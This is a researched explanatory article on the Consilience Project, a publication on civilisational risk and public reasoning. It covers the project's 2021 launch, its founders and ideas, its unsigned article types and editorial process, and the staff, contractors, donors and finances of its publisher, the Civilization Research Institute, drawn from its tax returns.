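# The Consilience Project: its founding, people, organisation and later activity

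## What is the Consilience Project, and how did it begin?

The Consilience Project is a free online publication about threats to civilisation and the decline of public reasoning. A group around the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger launched it publicly in spring 2021. The Civilization Research Institute (CRI), a small US nonprofit whose legal name is Civilization Research Initiative, publishes it and owns the copyright in its articles. The project no longer publishes regularly, but CRI still occasionally adds related pieces, according to the project's *About the Project*.

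The Consilience Project's website resembles an online magazine, with long essays, endnotes and no advertisements, but the people who started it wanted it to be "a new school of thought", according to Samo Burja, a political analyst on the startup team, who spoke on The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 034* in June 2021. CRI's programme descriptions, as they appear in Cause IQ's *Program areas at Civilization Research Institute*, class the project as both a publication and a think tank, and list it as one of CRI's programmes, alongside a separate one for research on catastrophic risk.

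### Consilience, sensemaking and metacrisis

The Consilience Project's glossary defines consilience as agreement between conclusions that different fields of study reach independently. For example, if tree-ring and harvest records both point to the same cold decade, and neither was compiled from the other, together they are stronger evidence for it than either is alone.

In practice, the project uses "consilience" in a weaker sense than the glossary's. The "Consilience lens" on its About page means combining several viewpoints to get a clearer picture. Schmachtenberger's examples were views from the left and the right, from different countries, and through the lenses of finance, culture or technology. Unlike tree rings and harvest records, which are independent of each other, two partisan accounts of a riot may both rest on the same wire report, so combining them may not bring anyone closer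 to what happened.

Sensemaking is the process by which people, alone or together, work out what is true and what matters in the world. Burja gave the example of someone who says "I don't know what I'm seeing", who can usually describe the scene but doesn't understand what is going on. A society can be in the same state. Burja argued that sensemaking in a free society has to be participatory, so that different centres of society can correct each other. Burja distinguished sensemaking from "meaning making", which concerns what people find worth caring about, and "choice making", which concerns how they decide. All of this depends on what the project calls the epistemic commons, the shared body of information and habits of reasoning behind public debate.

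"Metacrisis" is the project's name for the world's interconnected problems and the underlying dynamics said to produce them. On The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger gave a simple example of two connected problems. If a government planted vast areas with crops that take carbon dioxide out of the air, and fed them with nitrogen fertiliser, the carbon figures would improve for a while, and the programme would look successful if only carbon were measured. But the fertiliser would also create more dead zones in the ocean, which are stretches of water with too little oxygen for most animals.

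Most ecologists would agree with that much. The project's About page goes further and suggests that the metacrisis may serve as "a unified theory" of the present world. For that to be true, the problems would need to have common causes as well as side effects on one another. Schmachtenberger's main candidate for a common cause is rivalry multiplied by fast-growing technology. Each competitor adopts the more powerful tool because the others will, and somebody else bears the damage. The fertiliser case doesn't obviously fit, since a planner with too narrow a target could cause the problem without any rivals.

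### Schmachtenberger before the project

Schmachtenberger had worked out these ideas publicly before the project had a website, mostly in long recorded conversations. In March 2019 Charles Eisenstein (2019), a writer and podcaster, published one about social and technological processes that end by destroying themselves. On 12 August Schmachtenberger made his first appearance on The Jim Rutt Show (2019), which included segments on the limits of growth and on why tinkering with liberal democracy would not be enough. An episode of the Future Thinkers podcast, which Globehackers' *Daniel Schmachtenberger* outlines, covered "multi-polar traps", situations in which everyone keeps doing something harmful because anyone who stopped alone would lose to the rest.

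The talks on sensemaking came out of the same concern. The best known is probably *The War on Sensemaking*, a series made with the video channel Rebel Wisdom. Conversational Leadership, a website on dialogue and knowledge sharing, pointed newcomers to the series when it announced the upcoming Consilience Project. A second conversation with Rutt, also before the project's launch, was about how to improve sensemaking.

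Schmachtenberger also has a website, Civilization Emerging, which appears to be a personal site rather than an earlier version of the project. Its *About This Site* page describes a collection of his own public content, mostly podcasts and dialogues, with the first parts of an old series on "New Economics" and a few personal posts that began as social media notes. The page lists no staff. Sloww's *The Consilience Project 101*, a 2021 reader's guide, labels the site "Daniel's Personal Website", and Conversational Leadership's profile of Schmachtenberger lists it under "Blog".

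Civilization Emerging stayed open after the Consilience Project began. Its menu, which appears on *Addressing the Sensemaking Crisis*, links to the project and to CRI separately, and its About page refers readers to the project for most of the articles worth reading. The project inherited ideas from those years of talks but did not take over an existing organisation.

### From a tax ruling to a website

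The Consilience Project came from the Civilization Research Initiative (CRI). The US tax authorities recognised CRI as a charity in January 2020, more than a year before the publication appeared. CRI's 501c3lookup entry gives an address in Carlsbad, California, in care of Schmachtenberger. It lists a broad mission of research on world-scale issues, strategic analysis, and reports and educational materials for the public.

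Sloww lists a 20-slide deck from August 2020, along with an executive summary and a document on how to support the project. The Consilience Project's Executive Summary describes a nonprofit media organisation building "a novel type of educational news resource". It focuses on media literacy, on helping people notice bias and disinformation and understand opponents' views. The team already included intelligence analysts, researchers, educators and media professionals, and planned a test version of the site for the first quarter of 2021.

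Meanwhile the founders were gathering supporters. Rutt, who had worked on consumer online services since 1980, became an adviser near the beginning. Greg Thomas was also an adviser. He wrote about the project in Tune In To Leadership's *Democracy 3.0* (2021), which mentions a larger advisory group. People who wanted to help could join a Facebook group. In Civilization Emerging's *The Digital Porch*, one of the first questions Schmachtenberger was asked at The Stoa, an online discussion venue, was how a place like that could help the project.

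At least one founding essay predates the site's public opening. The P2P Foundation's wiki entry *Epistemic Commons* dates *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons* to 27 February 2021. Some of the first articles on current events also predate most of the theory they were meant to apply. Schmachtenberger called them early prototypes, meant to show that the team could "execute, not just talk theory".

Sources differ on when the site launched. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 030* (2021), released on 22 April, Schmachtenberger said the site had gone up within the last week as a "super, super early beta". The site was therefore public by 22 April, and perhaps a little earlier, since podcasts often come out some time after they are recorded. Conversational Leadership reported it open on 17 May, and the Gurteen Knowledge Blog (2021), which appears on the same website, reported on 20 June that the team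 had "now launched" it.

The site must have been public before that last date. In the interview with Burja that The Jim Rutt Show (2021) released on 15 June, Rutt discusses an article he had read on the site that morning. The June post may mark a fuller release, or only the day one blogger wrote about it. The best estimate for the start is April 2021, a few weeks later than planned.

Accounts also differ on who the founders were. Civilization Emerging's and Foresight Institute's pages titled *Daniel Schmachtenberger* both call him "a founder", and Helena's page of the same title calls him "a founding member", which implies that there were others. Integral Life's *Zach Stein* lists Zak Stein, a philosopher of education, as a co-founder of the project, but Club of Rome's *Stein, Zachary* credits him with co-founding CRI instead. Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems,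 uses the title "founding partner" for itself in its page *The Consilience Project*. The project's own About page gives people's present roles but names no founders.

Everyone agrees that Schmachtenberger was a founder, and Stein has the next strongest claim. Some of the disagreement about who founded the project probably comes from people treating CRI and its publication as the same thing.

### The mission in 2021

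The fullest statements of what the founders wanted are in the two interviews with Rutt. He disclosed the advisory role both times, and warned listeners to the second that he might be nicer to Burja than usual. The interviews are good evidence of the founders' intentions, but Rutt did little to test their reasoning.

Schmachtenberger's three-part account of the mission began with the claim that the world now faces problems of a new kind, because a change in quantity can become a change in type. For most of history, weapons grew stronger by degrees, and when a civilisation failed, it failed locally. Nuclear weapons continued that progression, but they also meant that a war could ruin the whole planet, so the great powers could no longer settle disputes by fighting each other. The post-war answer was trade and growth. Countries that depended on one another would have less reason to fight, and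 all could get richer without taking anything by force. He said this prevented a third world war for about 75 years, but it also pushed consumption towards the planet's limits and left everyone dependent on supply chains in which one break can spread, as happened during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The second part, the need for new institutions, followed from this. Markets, legislatures and charities tend to define a problem narrowly, solve it on those terms and push the harm elsewhere. Schmachtenberger's example was carbon credits. If some countries accept the cost and others refuse, power may shift towards those that refused, which could include autocracies. People who expect this will lobby against the scheme, and much of the available effort goes into the fight.

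The third part was cultural. Whoever controls powerful technology could impose new institutions on everyone else, but Schmachtenberger wanted new institutions to "arise from the people". That requires a public able to understand the issues and reason with opponents. *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons* argues that voters in a democracy have to understand the world because they make the decisions, whereas a monarchy can get by if only the monarch and a few advisers understand it. The essay concludes that new institutions will have to come out of a new cultural movement.

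The essay's historical support is thin. It cites the Weimar Republic and the Second Spanish Republic as democracies that lacked the necessary culture, but it doesn't weigh the economic depression that helped bring down Weimar or the military revolt that began the war against the Spanish Republic.

The step from understanding problems to building institutions most needs defending. Schmachtenberger knew the common complaint that people already hear too much about problems and should get on with solutions. He replied that people misunderstand the problems because they look at climate change or racism in isolation and miss what produces them and how they interact. Even if he is right, a reader could agree with every essay and still have no means of building a new kind of legislature, and Rutt didn't press him on this.

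The project's ambition had also grown since the planning stage. The Executive Summary focused on media literacy and public dialogue, but the home page that Thomas quoted in 2021 put "new forms of collective intelligence and governance" first.

### Publishing and "movement catalyzing"

The founders planned a second branch to address the gap between readers and institutions. The first branch would publish essays on theory, assessments of current situations, and studies of how contested news stories spread. The second would help a movement to form, and the Executive Summary lists three ways it would do so. Innovation prizes would reward projects on topics such as journalism's incentives, civics teaching or peer review. Forums would bring experts together to reach a shared understanding of important topics. The project would also curate the best public research tools, data sets and news sources.

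By April 2021 the emphasis had moved to groups that already existed. Schmachtenberger believed that people reforming social media, schools or journalism were already part of a movement but didn't recognise it, because each saw only their own field. The project planned to find these groups, share its research with them and perhaps direct attention and money to them. It also hoped to design online forums that rewarded good-faith argument. Very little of this had started. Schmachtenberger said the team was beginning with publishing and would already be doing more if it had the people.

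Both branches assumed that others would do most of the work, so the project said it did not want to replace the press or the schools. Schmachtenberger said the job of the press, which includes local reporting and many specialisms, was "humongous" and that the project "couldn't begin" to do it. Its essays would cover what any society needs from journalism and education, how both had decayed in the West, and what adequate versions might look like. The team would also publish its methods for newsrooms and bloggers to copy, and Burja said they would be happy to see imitators.

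The project aimed to reach everybody eventually, but it began with a much smaller audience. Schmachtenberger described the initial reader as an educated adult with no specialist training who cared enough to spend half an hour on an article and look up a word or two. The most likely readers were people already worried about catastrophic risk who found both the United Nations' development goals and Silicon Valley's optimism inadequate. Podcasts and animations would follow, including one that a high-school student could enjoy. Schmachtenberger said the project started with the difficult version because it is easier to make a low-resolution picture from a high-resolution one than the reverse.

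The founders also planned to shut the project down after five years, apart perhaps from a small archive, and hold a public post-mortem. Schmachtenberger reasoned that an organisation that depends on a problem has a motive never to solve it. A fixed end would also reassure other groups that the project wasn't competing with them, since it could only look successful at the post-mortem if they had done better work. According to Helena's page, a movement without a lasting centre also leaves nothing for anyone to capture. Burja argued that the project would have no reason to continue after five years, because it would either have met its goals or shown that its approach had failed. Counted from the April beta, the five years ended in April 2026.

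## What did it publish, and why are the articles unsigned?

The project began with its publishing branch. It published theoretical essays (the Foundation series), articles on current events ("situational assessments"), and studies of contested news stories (MetaNews).

### How the three types fit together

Schmachtenberger said on The Jim Rutt Show that the team was writing a series instead of a single book so that readers could start wherever they liked. The essays would refer to each other and explain what older theories, such as libertarianism or socialism, got right and where they fail in a world of drones and Facebook.

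Schmachtenberger granted that The Economist and Foreign Affairs already publish good assessments of world events. The project's articles would add theory and look at each topic from several political and national viewpoints. An article on rivalry between the US and China, for instance, would use general principles about how civilisations decay and how multi-polar traps work. The early articles were less ambitious. In one on French secularism, The Consilience Project argued that French and American policies on religion differ less than they seem to. In another, it credited Taiwan's low COVID-19 death toll in 2020 partly to a government that listens to its citizens online. A senior health official there had learned of the new disease from a popular post on a message board.

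MetaNews was for topics on which an assessment would not persuade readers. Schmachtenberger said that if the team published an assessment on vaccines or climate change, readers would treat it as one more opinion and accept or reject it according to their side. The team would first have to show how each side came to its beliefs. Readers would then develop a "memetic immune system", meaning they would notice cherry-picked statistics in news they liked as well as news they didn't.

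The plan had changed since 2020, when The Consilience Project's *Executive Summary* listed News, MetaNews and Education. Only MetaNews kept its name. Situational assessments look like the successor to News, while the Foundation series replaced the planned lessons in media literacy and civics with social theory. According to Sloww, the three types are collectively called "The Consilience Papers".

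Burja also hoped that the assessments would win readers for the other articles. An expert on Taiwan would find the Taiwan article sound and go on to read the others. This would be the reverse of Gell-Mann amnesia, in which people notice that a journalist has got their own field wrong but still trust the next story. Finding one article sound is a fair reason to try another, but weak evidence that the other is right, especially if different people wrote it.

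### How many articles, and when?

Sloww counted 18 articles in the project's first year, about one every three weeks. It didn't sort them by type, but interviews, labels and a reading list from the time identify the type of nine articles. The latest of the nine is *The Endgames of Bad Faith Communication* (2022), which originally had the label "Foundation".

| Article | Type | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
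| *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons* | Foundation | 27 February 2021 | The Jim Rutt Show (type); P2P Foundation (date) |
| *Challenges to Making Sense of the 21st Century* | Foundation | By April 2021 | The Jim Rutt Show |
| *An "Infodemic" Plaguing the Pandemic Response* | Foundation | 2021 | Tune In To Leadership |
| *We Don't Make Propaganda, They Do!* | Foundation | 2021 | Tune In To Leadership |
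| *The Endgames of Bad Faith Communication* | Foundation | 23 February 2022 | The Consilience Project |
| Article on China in East Africa | Situational assessment | By April 2021 | The Jim Rutt Show |
| Article on French secularism | Situational assessment | By April 2021 | The Jim Rutt Show |
| *Taiwan's Digital Democracy* | Situational assessment | By June 2021 | The Jim Rutt Show |
| *Were Pallets of Bricks Planted at Black Lives Matter Protests?* | MetaNews | By April 2021 | The Jim Rutt Show |

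Much of the writing was about propaganda. *The End of Propaganda* is the third part of a series, and another essay compares information war to the nuclear arms race. Four of the five themes in Sloww's guide to the first 18 articles concern propaganda, information war or manipulation. Schmachtenberger had also promised essays on governance and resource allocation, but neither topic has its own heading in the guide.

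The three labels no longer appear on the site's front page. It now shows four pieces, including *The Endgames of Bad Faith Communication*, each labelled "Feature Article".

### A MetaNews article step by step

The bricks article was the only MetaNews piece on the site in April 2021. Schmachtenberger said the work was so laborious that the team had picked an easy case. The story came from the first days of the protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. Videos showed piles of bricks near protest sites, and people on several sides said someone had left them there to provoke violence.

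The Consilience Project began with four possible explanations for reports of brick piles at demonstrations: somebody had planted the bricks to tempt demonstrators, demonstrators had planted them, the bricks were for nearby building work, or there were no piles. The explanation could differ from city to city. The team mainly wanted to know whether the press had found out the truth.

To answer it, the team looked at coverage from 30 May to 9 June. They sifted more than 1,000 stories from Media Cloud, a public news database, and kept just under 70 that mentioned the bricks and had been widely shared. They sorted these by theme and examined the arguments and evidence in each. Schmachtenberger described a more exhaustive review on the podcast, saying the team had processed every article on the subject, a couple of thousand in all. The team's conclusions about "the media" depend on the smaller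 sample, which the researchers chose themselves to be representative.

A timeline followed. Overnight on 29–30 May, a protester in Dallas filmed a pile of bricks outside the courthouse and called it a set-up. On 31 May, the right-wing site Breitbart ran a story about the video, including a reply that hinted at Antifa, a loose movement of far-left activists. On 2 June, the White House posted a compilation of seven clips and blamed Antifa. Meanwhile, reporters at NBC News, BuzzFeed News and the BBC were tracing piles to construction projects. NBC found bricks at the Dallas site in a Google Street View image from February.

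The article is most useful in separating two claims: that agents provocateurs (people trying to turn a peaceful protest violent) were at work, and that they had planted the bricks. Journalists kept confusing the two. Some treated each debunked pile as evidence against provocateurs in general, while others took any bricks near a protest as proof of them. The February image is good evidence that provocateurs did not plant the bricks in Dallas, but it has no bearing on whether anyone in the crowd was trying to start a riot.

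The team concluded that most of the specific claims about bricks were wrong and found little evidence of coordinated planting. It left the question of provocateurs open and suggested the Scottish verdict "Not Proven".

The team was not equally strict with all its evidence. It criticised the Associated Press for accepting a Texas police chief's explanation of one pile without corroboration, yet it thought police spokespeople had "strong reasons" for saying that agitators were present. This can be defended, because it takes less evidence to keep a question open than to close it. However, the team acknowledged that nobody could prove that there were no provocateurs at any protest in the country, so without a confirmed case the only possible verdict was "Not Proven".

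An ordinary fact-check is narrower. Fact-checkers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center reviewed five social media posts for *Bricks Were Placed for Construction, Not to Incite Protesters* and found no evidence that the bricks had been staged. PolitiFact asked police departments, and San Francisco's replied that the bricks there were for a construction project. The MetaNews team largely agreed with them about the bricks, but it also examined the coverage and added nine boxes that teach readers skills such as ranking explanations by plausibility. The Consilience Project argued in *How to Mislead with Facts* that fact-checking is necessary but often not enough, because true facts can support a false conclusion.

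The fact-checks would still have been more useful than the MetaNews article to a protester who saw a pile of bricks in June 2020. Burja admitted that the story was no longer viral by the time the article appeared.

### *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons*

This essay sets out the theory behind the exercise. The Consilience Project gave three reasons why a democracy depends on a healthy epistemic commons. Voters need to understand what they are deciding, and their consent makes a government legitimate only if they understand what they are consenting to. An informed public is also the last defence against concentrated power, because people with enough money and influence can get around courts, elections and regulators. The essay describes free speech, a free press, public education and the postal system as former supports of the epistemic commons in the US, and blames their decline on partisan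 news conglomerates, the collapse of local papers, unequal universities and social media. Its model of a healthy epistemic commons is less convincing, because the eighteenth-century world of salons, cafés and letter-writers was a small educated network in an age when most American adults couldn't vote. Burja raised a similar doubt about democracy itself ("Did we even ever see it?") when he discussed the essay with Rutt.

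### How the team wrote

On The Jim Rutt Show, Burja gave the fullest account of the project's editorial process. Team members pitched topics they thought people most needed to understand. One or two principal researchers then laid out the basic arguments, and colleagues disputed those arguments without worrying about how the public would receive the piece. An editor cleaned up the prose at the end. An article might take a month.

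The aim was to give readers explanations they could later use on other subjects. Burja compared this to mathematics, where a person who can't produce a proof may still be able to check one. He thought readers could learn to tell a good analysis of energy policy from a bad one, though he didn't expect them to do the technical analysis themselves.

Burja also wanted the team to investigate its sources. Before relying on a nonprofit's report about what a North Korean electromagnetic attack would do to the American power grid, for example, the team would ask whether that nonprofit only produces reports that point towards war with North Korea. The argument might still be sound, but a reader should check it more carefully if its source has an agenda.

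### Collective attribution

Readers of the Consilience Project can't make the same check on its authors, because its rule of collective attribution credits every article to "the House", without individual bylines. Rutt said on the show that he had proposed this rule. He thought a journalist with a byline is always partly promoting a personal brand, which makes the writing more flamboyant than it needs to be, and he judged the project's "sober" articles confirmed this.

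The Consilience Project gives four reasons for the rule:

- Readers engage with the content, and don't trust or distrust it because of who wrote it.
- Writers can be truthful without fear of professional, personal or political reprisal.
- Writers have no personal fame to gain by changing an article to make it more popular.
- The whole team supports every piece, and nobody favours the ones they led.

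The first reason works best for an essay of pure argument, where everything needed to judge it is on the page. It works less well for the Taiwan article, where readers also have to trust judgements about a foreign country's government, industry and army. To support its pessimism about Taiwan's defences, the article cites the China analyst Tanner Greer and mentions his nine months of interviews with officers, officials and conscripts. Its authors evidently thought it would help readers to know who Greer was and how he had found out. Endnotes let readers check the facts an author included, but they are little help with what the author left out, which is where an undisclosed interest would do most damage.

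Protection from reprisal is a better argument for leaving articles unsigned, particularly for anyone writing about China or a former employer. The protection is limited, because the project's website lists its team by name, so a government or employer angered by an article would have a list of people to suspect even without knowing who wrote it.

The argument about ego also has some force, although an organisation can want to be popular too. The last of the four reasons fits Burja's description of articles as team efforts. Listing everyone who worked on a piece would have recognised the team just as well, but without the other benefits.

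The anonymity was incomplete in practice. In the rough transcript of his interview, Burja appears to say that he contributed to *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons*, and Rutt said he understood that Burja had been involved in the Taiwan article. Burja runs Bismarck Analysis, a consulting firm that studies political institutions. This gives him relevant experience for an article on Taiwan's government, but it is also a business interest that some readers might want to know about. People who read only the article could not learn of his reported involvement, which was discussed on the podcast.

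Some readers also credited the unsigned work to Daniel Schmachtenberger, the best-known member of the team, although leaving articles unsigned was supposed to keep personalities out of it. P2P Foundation quotes the opening of *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons* under his name, and Sloww calls the whole publication "Daniel Schmachtenberger's project".

The project's About page describes the views in the articles as those of CRI as an organisation, which "assumes full responsibility for the content". A disclaimer adds that an article may not represent the view of every team member, and that members' posts elsewhere online may not represent the project. This is normal for an institution. Because the articles are also unsigned, however, a reader who finds a mistake can hold CRI to account but can't identify any individual responsible for the argument.

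The Economist also leaves most of its articles unsigned, but it has been publishing since 1843, and subscribers can judge a new article by years of earlier ones. The Consilience Project asked readers for similar trust after a handful of articles. A short note with each piece on the writers' expertise and any conflicts of interest would have helped readers decide how far to trust it, without naming anyone.

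### Terms of access

The articles are free to read, and the project promises never to put its content behind a paywall, carry paid advertising or sell its readers' data. It relies on donations rather than income from the articles or the site, and has rules meant to keep donors from influencing the content.

Non-commercial publications may reprint the articles if they don't shorten or change the text. Anyone who wants to abridge or edit an article, or include it in something sold for profit, needs the project's express consent. These terms seem strict for founders who hoped for imitators, but they cover only the text, so newsrooms and bloggers can copy the MetaNews method without asking.

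## Who did the work, and who paid for it?

CRI publishes the Consilience Project, which is not a separate legal body, so CRI takes the donations, hires the writers and files the tax returns. CRI is a corporation with 501(c)(3) status, the US tax status of a charity, which makes donations to it tax-deductible. Its taxpayer number is 84-4016495. 501c3lookup lists its official category as the environment, in a subgroup for research institutes.

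Each year CRI files a Form 990, the public return in which a US nonprofit reports its income, spending, directors and highest-paid contractors. Several free databases copy figures from these returns, sometimes with mistakes. Grantable mislabels CRI's return as a 990-PF, the form for private foundations. Lucido shows no expenses for 2023, although it lists about $204,000 in pay that year. Apart from that gap, the databases give the same yearly totals for CRI wherever they overlap.

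The returns cover everything CRI does. Besides the publication and its research on catastrophic risk, CRI advises leaders in government, business and civic life, and counts its staff's podcasts and lectures as public education. Cause IQ doesn't list a separate cost for each programme, so CRI's total spending is only an upper limit on what the Consilience Project cost.

### The directors

CRI reported the same five directors in 2022 and 2024. Schmachtenberger is president and chief executive, and Mia Grable is secretary and treasurer. The other three, Sam Feinburg, Tristan Harris and Anne-Marie Keppel, are unpaid and each work about two hours a week.

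Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against the harms of social media, and is also listed among the project's advisers. In the April 2021 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger described the Center's work as part of the cultural movement the project hoped to support. Harris therefore brought relevant knowledge to the board, but was also an ally of the person it supervised.

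Schmachtenberger and Grable were CRI's only two employees in 2022, according to Intellispect, a database with an extract of that year's return. Give Freely also lists eight volunteers. The unpaid directors outnumber the paid ones, which is a basic safeguard in a charity whose chief executive is also its best-known thinker, but at two hours a week they have little time to provide oversight.

Schmachtenberger was paid $105,000 in 2022 and $242,250 in 2024, for a reported 80 hours a week. CRI's highest salary in 2023, presumably his, was $180,000. Between 2022 and 2024 his pay fell from about 7% of CRI's spending to under 6%, because that spending nearly tripled.

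CRI reported paying Grable $14,000 in 2022 for 50 hours a week, which would be about $5 an hour over a full year. Grable may have been on the payroll for only part of the year. In 2024, CRI reported $24,000 for 20 hours a week.

### Team, contributors and advisers

The Consilience Project now lists a core team of 13. Schmachtenberger works on strategy. Zak Stein, whose background is in education and psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities), works on editorial matters and strategy. Alex Randall, who previously worked in the UK government, works on editorial matters and policy. Four people do research or theory: Jake Matatyaou, Andrea Owe, Adrian Hindes and Christopher Eddy. Bob Gray and Paul Hughes handle design and branding, and Leah Elliott Hamilton, a teacher and poet, gives editorial support. Grable, Tali Edid and Sammi Fischer run operations and administration.

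Four more people appear as contributors. Samo Burja and Ben Landau-Taylor work at Burja's firm, Bismarck Analysis, where Landau-Taylor studies industrial economics. Jess Webb is a former military intelligence analyst, and Julia Pope is a former radio journalist who works on communications and partnerships. With the core team, that makes 17 people, which is consistent with the Second Renaissance directory's listing of the project's size as 11 to 20.

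The advisers were a much larger group. An older version of the About page, with a 2021 copyright line, has 76 names in a single list. It includes all 17 of the current team and contributors, and most of the other 59 were apparently advisers. The list seems to mix people from different years, so it doesn't show who was involved at the launch.

The list covers a wide range of occupations, including the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, the science broadcaster Liv Boeree and R.P. Eddy, a former director at the White House National Security Council. It also includes Rob Goldman, a former vice-president of advertising at Facebook, whose business model Schmachtenberger blamed for much of the damage to public debate. The project promised to recruit from across the political spectrum, but the list gives people's professions and not their politics, so a reader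 can't tell from it whether the project did.

Some advisers influenced the publication. Rutt proposed leaving the articles unsigned, and Schmachtenberger credited him with the name "foundation series". It is unclear how much most of the others did. The older text describes them as supporters of the project's "central aim of better public education and dialogue", which does not establish that they worked on the articles.

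Several advisers also helped the project or its ideas reach an audience. Besides Rutt, with his podcast, they included David Fuller, who founded Rebel Wisdom, the channel behind *The War on Sensemaking*; Michel Bauwens, whose P2P Foundation reproduced part of *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons* on its wiki; and Greg Thomas, who wrote about the project in 2021. Rutt and Thomas were open about their roles, but much of the early attention came from friends of the project and is weak evidence of wider interest.

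### Who was paid in 2022

With only two employees, CRI bought most of its work from outside. It spent $1,487,075 in 2022, and about 78% of that went on fees for management and other services, not counting lawyers and accountants. Officers' pay came to $119,000, and CRI reported no other salaries. These were the five highest-paid contractors:

| Contractor | Work | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Bismarck | Situational assessments | $170,000 |
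| Jess Webb | Website and other online technical needs | $161,000 |
| Zak Stein | Papers on social theory | $150,500 |
| Essential Expertise Corporation | Compliance and HR consulting | $119,208 |
| Julia Pope | Communication with donors | $116,000 |

Together they received $716,708, or about 48% of CRI's spending. All five earned more from CRI than its chief executive did.

Webb, Pope and Burja's firm were among the people and businesses CRI paid the most, so "contributor" was not a label for occasional helpers. Job titles are also an uncertain guide to what people did. The About page gives Webb's field as "social network intelligence", but CRI paid Webb to manage the website. Either the job changed or the page describes Webb's expertise rather than the work.

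The return also gives some evidence of who wrote the unsigned articles, though not who wrote any particular one. Social theory was the subject of the Foundation series, so Stein probably wrote or drafted part of it. Bismarck was paid to produce situational assessments. CRI also circulated white papers privately, and some of the 2022 work may have gone into those.

If all of Stein's and Bismarck's work was for the publication, writing cost at least $320,500, or a little over a fifth of CRI's spending. Adding Webb's work on the website brings the figure to about a third. The Consilience Project probably cost more than this, since editors, designers and managers also had to be paid, but the return doesn't allow a closer estimate.

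Hiring contractors suited a publication that planned to close after five years, because CRI could pay specialists for the work it needed and then stop. The arrangement also had overheads, as CRI paid more for compliance and HR consulting than it paid Schmachtenberger. That seems a lot for an organisation with two employees, though the consultants may have handled the contractors as well.

### Bismarck and Helena

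The older About page lists Bismarck and Helena as partner organisations. It doesn't mention any payment to Bismarck, which was CRI's highest-paid contractor in 2022. The return spells the name "Bismark LLC", but the work matches. Burja was also on the project's startup team, so he helped build a publication that became a customer of his firm.

This is not improper in itself. Charities often buy services from people they know, and Burja was not one of CRI's directors in 2022. A firm that already studied institutions was a sensible source of analysis for a small team writing about Taiwan or East Africa. But "partner" suggests an organisation that shares a cause, and most readers would not guess that Bismarck was also selling articles to the project. Since the articles had no bylines, it would have been useful for the About page to say that Bismarck was paid to produce some of them.

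Helena's role is less clear. Henry Elkus and Zachary Bohn founded Helena in 2015, according to its *FIRST PRINCIPLES*, and Schmachtenberger is a member. Helena runs both non-profit and for-profit projects, and its page on the Consilience Project lists the project as non-profit.

According to that page, Helena generally operates its non-profit projects through non-profit entities, including its own charity, the Helena Group Foundation, which lead and fund them. Read literally, this would make Helena an operator of the Consilience Project, and perhaps a funder, but the passage isn't specific to the project, and the same page calls the project a non-profit organisation with which Helena "is partnering". CRI's copyright ownership and responsibility for the articles also suggest that CRI was in charge.

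Helena may still have given money, as it sometimes makes grants to other nonprofits. The list of CRI's known grants doesn't include one from Helena, but that list is drawn from the returns of private foundations, which wouldn't show a grant from a public charity. It is safest to describe Helena as an early partner that promoted the project and whose financial contribution, if any, is unknown.

### CRI's income and spending

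CRI's finances changed a great deal between 2022 and 2024, as Grantable's figures show:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2,265,045 | $1,487,075 | +$777,970 | $1,650,369 |
| 2023 | $4,094,131 | $3,142,538 | +$951,593 | $2,692,074 |
| 2024 | $2,154,946 | $4,305,079 | −$2,150,133 | $483,228 |

The expenses for 2023 and 2024 come from Grantable alone, but they are consistent with the other figures. In both years the surplus or deficit is within $100,000 of the change in CRI's assets, and ordinary changes in unpaid bills could explain the difference.

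The 2022 balance sheet also gives a rough idea of the earlier years. CRI ended 2022 with net assets of about $1.54 million. Subtracting that year's surplus leaves about $760,000 at the start of 2022, which is probably about how much more CRI raised than it spent in 2020 and 2021. Intellispect calculates that revenue fell by an average of 0.3% a year over the three years to 2022. This suggests that CRI was already raising something like $2 million a year at the beginning, although revenue may have varied widely from year to year.

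In April 2021 Schmachtenberger said movement building had started slowly because of a shortage of people and of money to pay them. Money was less of an obstacle by the end of 2022, when CRI had $1,585,226 in cash, enough for more than a year at its 2022 rate of spending. Some of that cash may have arrived late in the year, and a cautious charity keeps a reserve, but CRI could have afforded more staff than it had.

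In 2024, CRI's revenue fell by almost half while its spending grew by more than a third. Its remaining assets at the end of the year would have covered about six weeks of spending at the 2024 rate, so in 2025 it needed either new donations or large cuts. Grantable's data, last updated in March 2026, end with 2024. CRI's 2025 return was not due until May 2026, and charities can get a six-month extension.

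### The known donors

The largest known donor is the NoVo Foundation, which Peter and Jennifer Buffett set up with money from Peter's father, the investor Warren Buffett. Granted AI lists these grants to CRI, taken from the returns of the foundations that made them:

| Foundation | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret M Bloomfield Family Foundation | 2020 | $100,000 |
| Yavanna Foundation | 2021 | $25,000 |
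| NoVo Foundation | 2022 | $1,000,000 |
| NoVo Foundation | 2022 | $1,000,000 |
| NoVo Foundation | 2023 | $2,000,000 |

The two identical NoVo entries for 2022 could be two payments, or one payment that the database counted twice, for instance because NoVo filed a corrected return. CRI received $2,264,742 in contributions that year, which is enough to include either amount, so its revenue can't show which is right. Granted AI's total of $4.1 million includes both entries.

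CRI depended heavily on NoVo whether or not the duplicate is a mistake. If it is, NoVo gave $3 million over the two years, about 47% of CRI's revenue. If both payments are real, it gave $4 million, about 63%. These shares are approximate because a foundation and its recipient may record a grant in different years. US tax rules class CRI as a publicly supported charity, but that doesn't mean most of its money came from small donors.

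The sources of the rest are mostly unknown. CRI raised about $8.5 million from 2022 to 2024, and even the higher NoVo figure accounts for less than half of it. The list shows no foundation grant for 2024, when CRI raised over $2 million. That money could have come from individuals or from other charities whose grants the list doesn't cover. Charities like CRI report their large donors to the tax authorities but can keep the names private. Under the IRS instructions for the form, only parts of the contributor list can be open to the public.

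### The promises about money

The Consilience Project promised to rely only on donations, and the 2022 return supports this. CRI's revenue was all contributions except for $303 of investment income. CRI reported no income from advertising, royalties or services, so it doesn't seem to have charged the leaders it advised. Investment income was also tiny in 2023 and 2024, although the summaries for those years don't break down the rest of the revenue.

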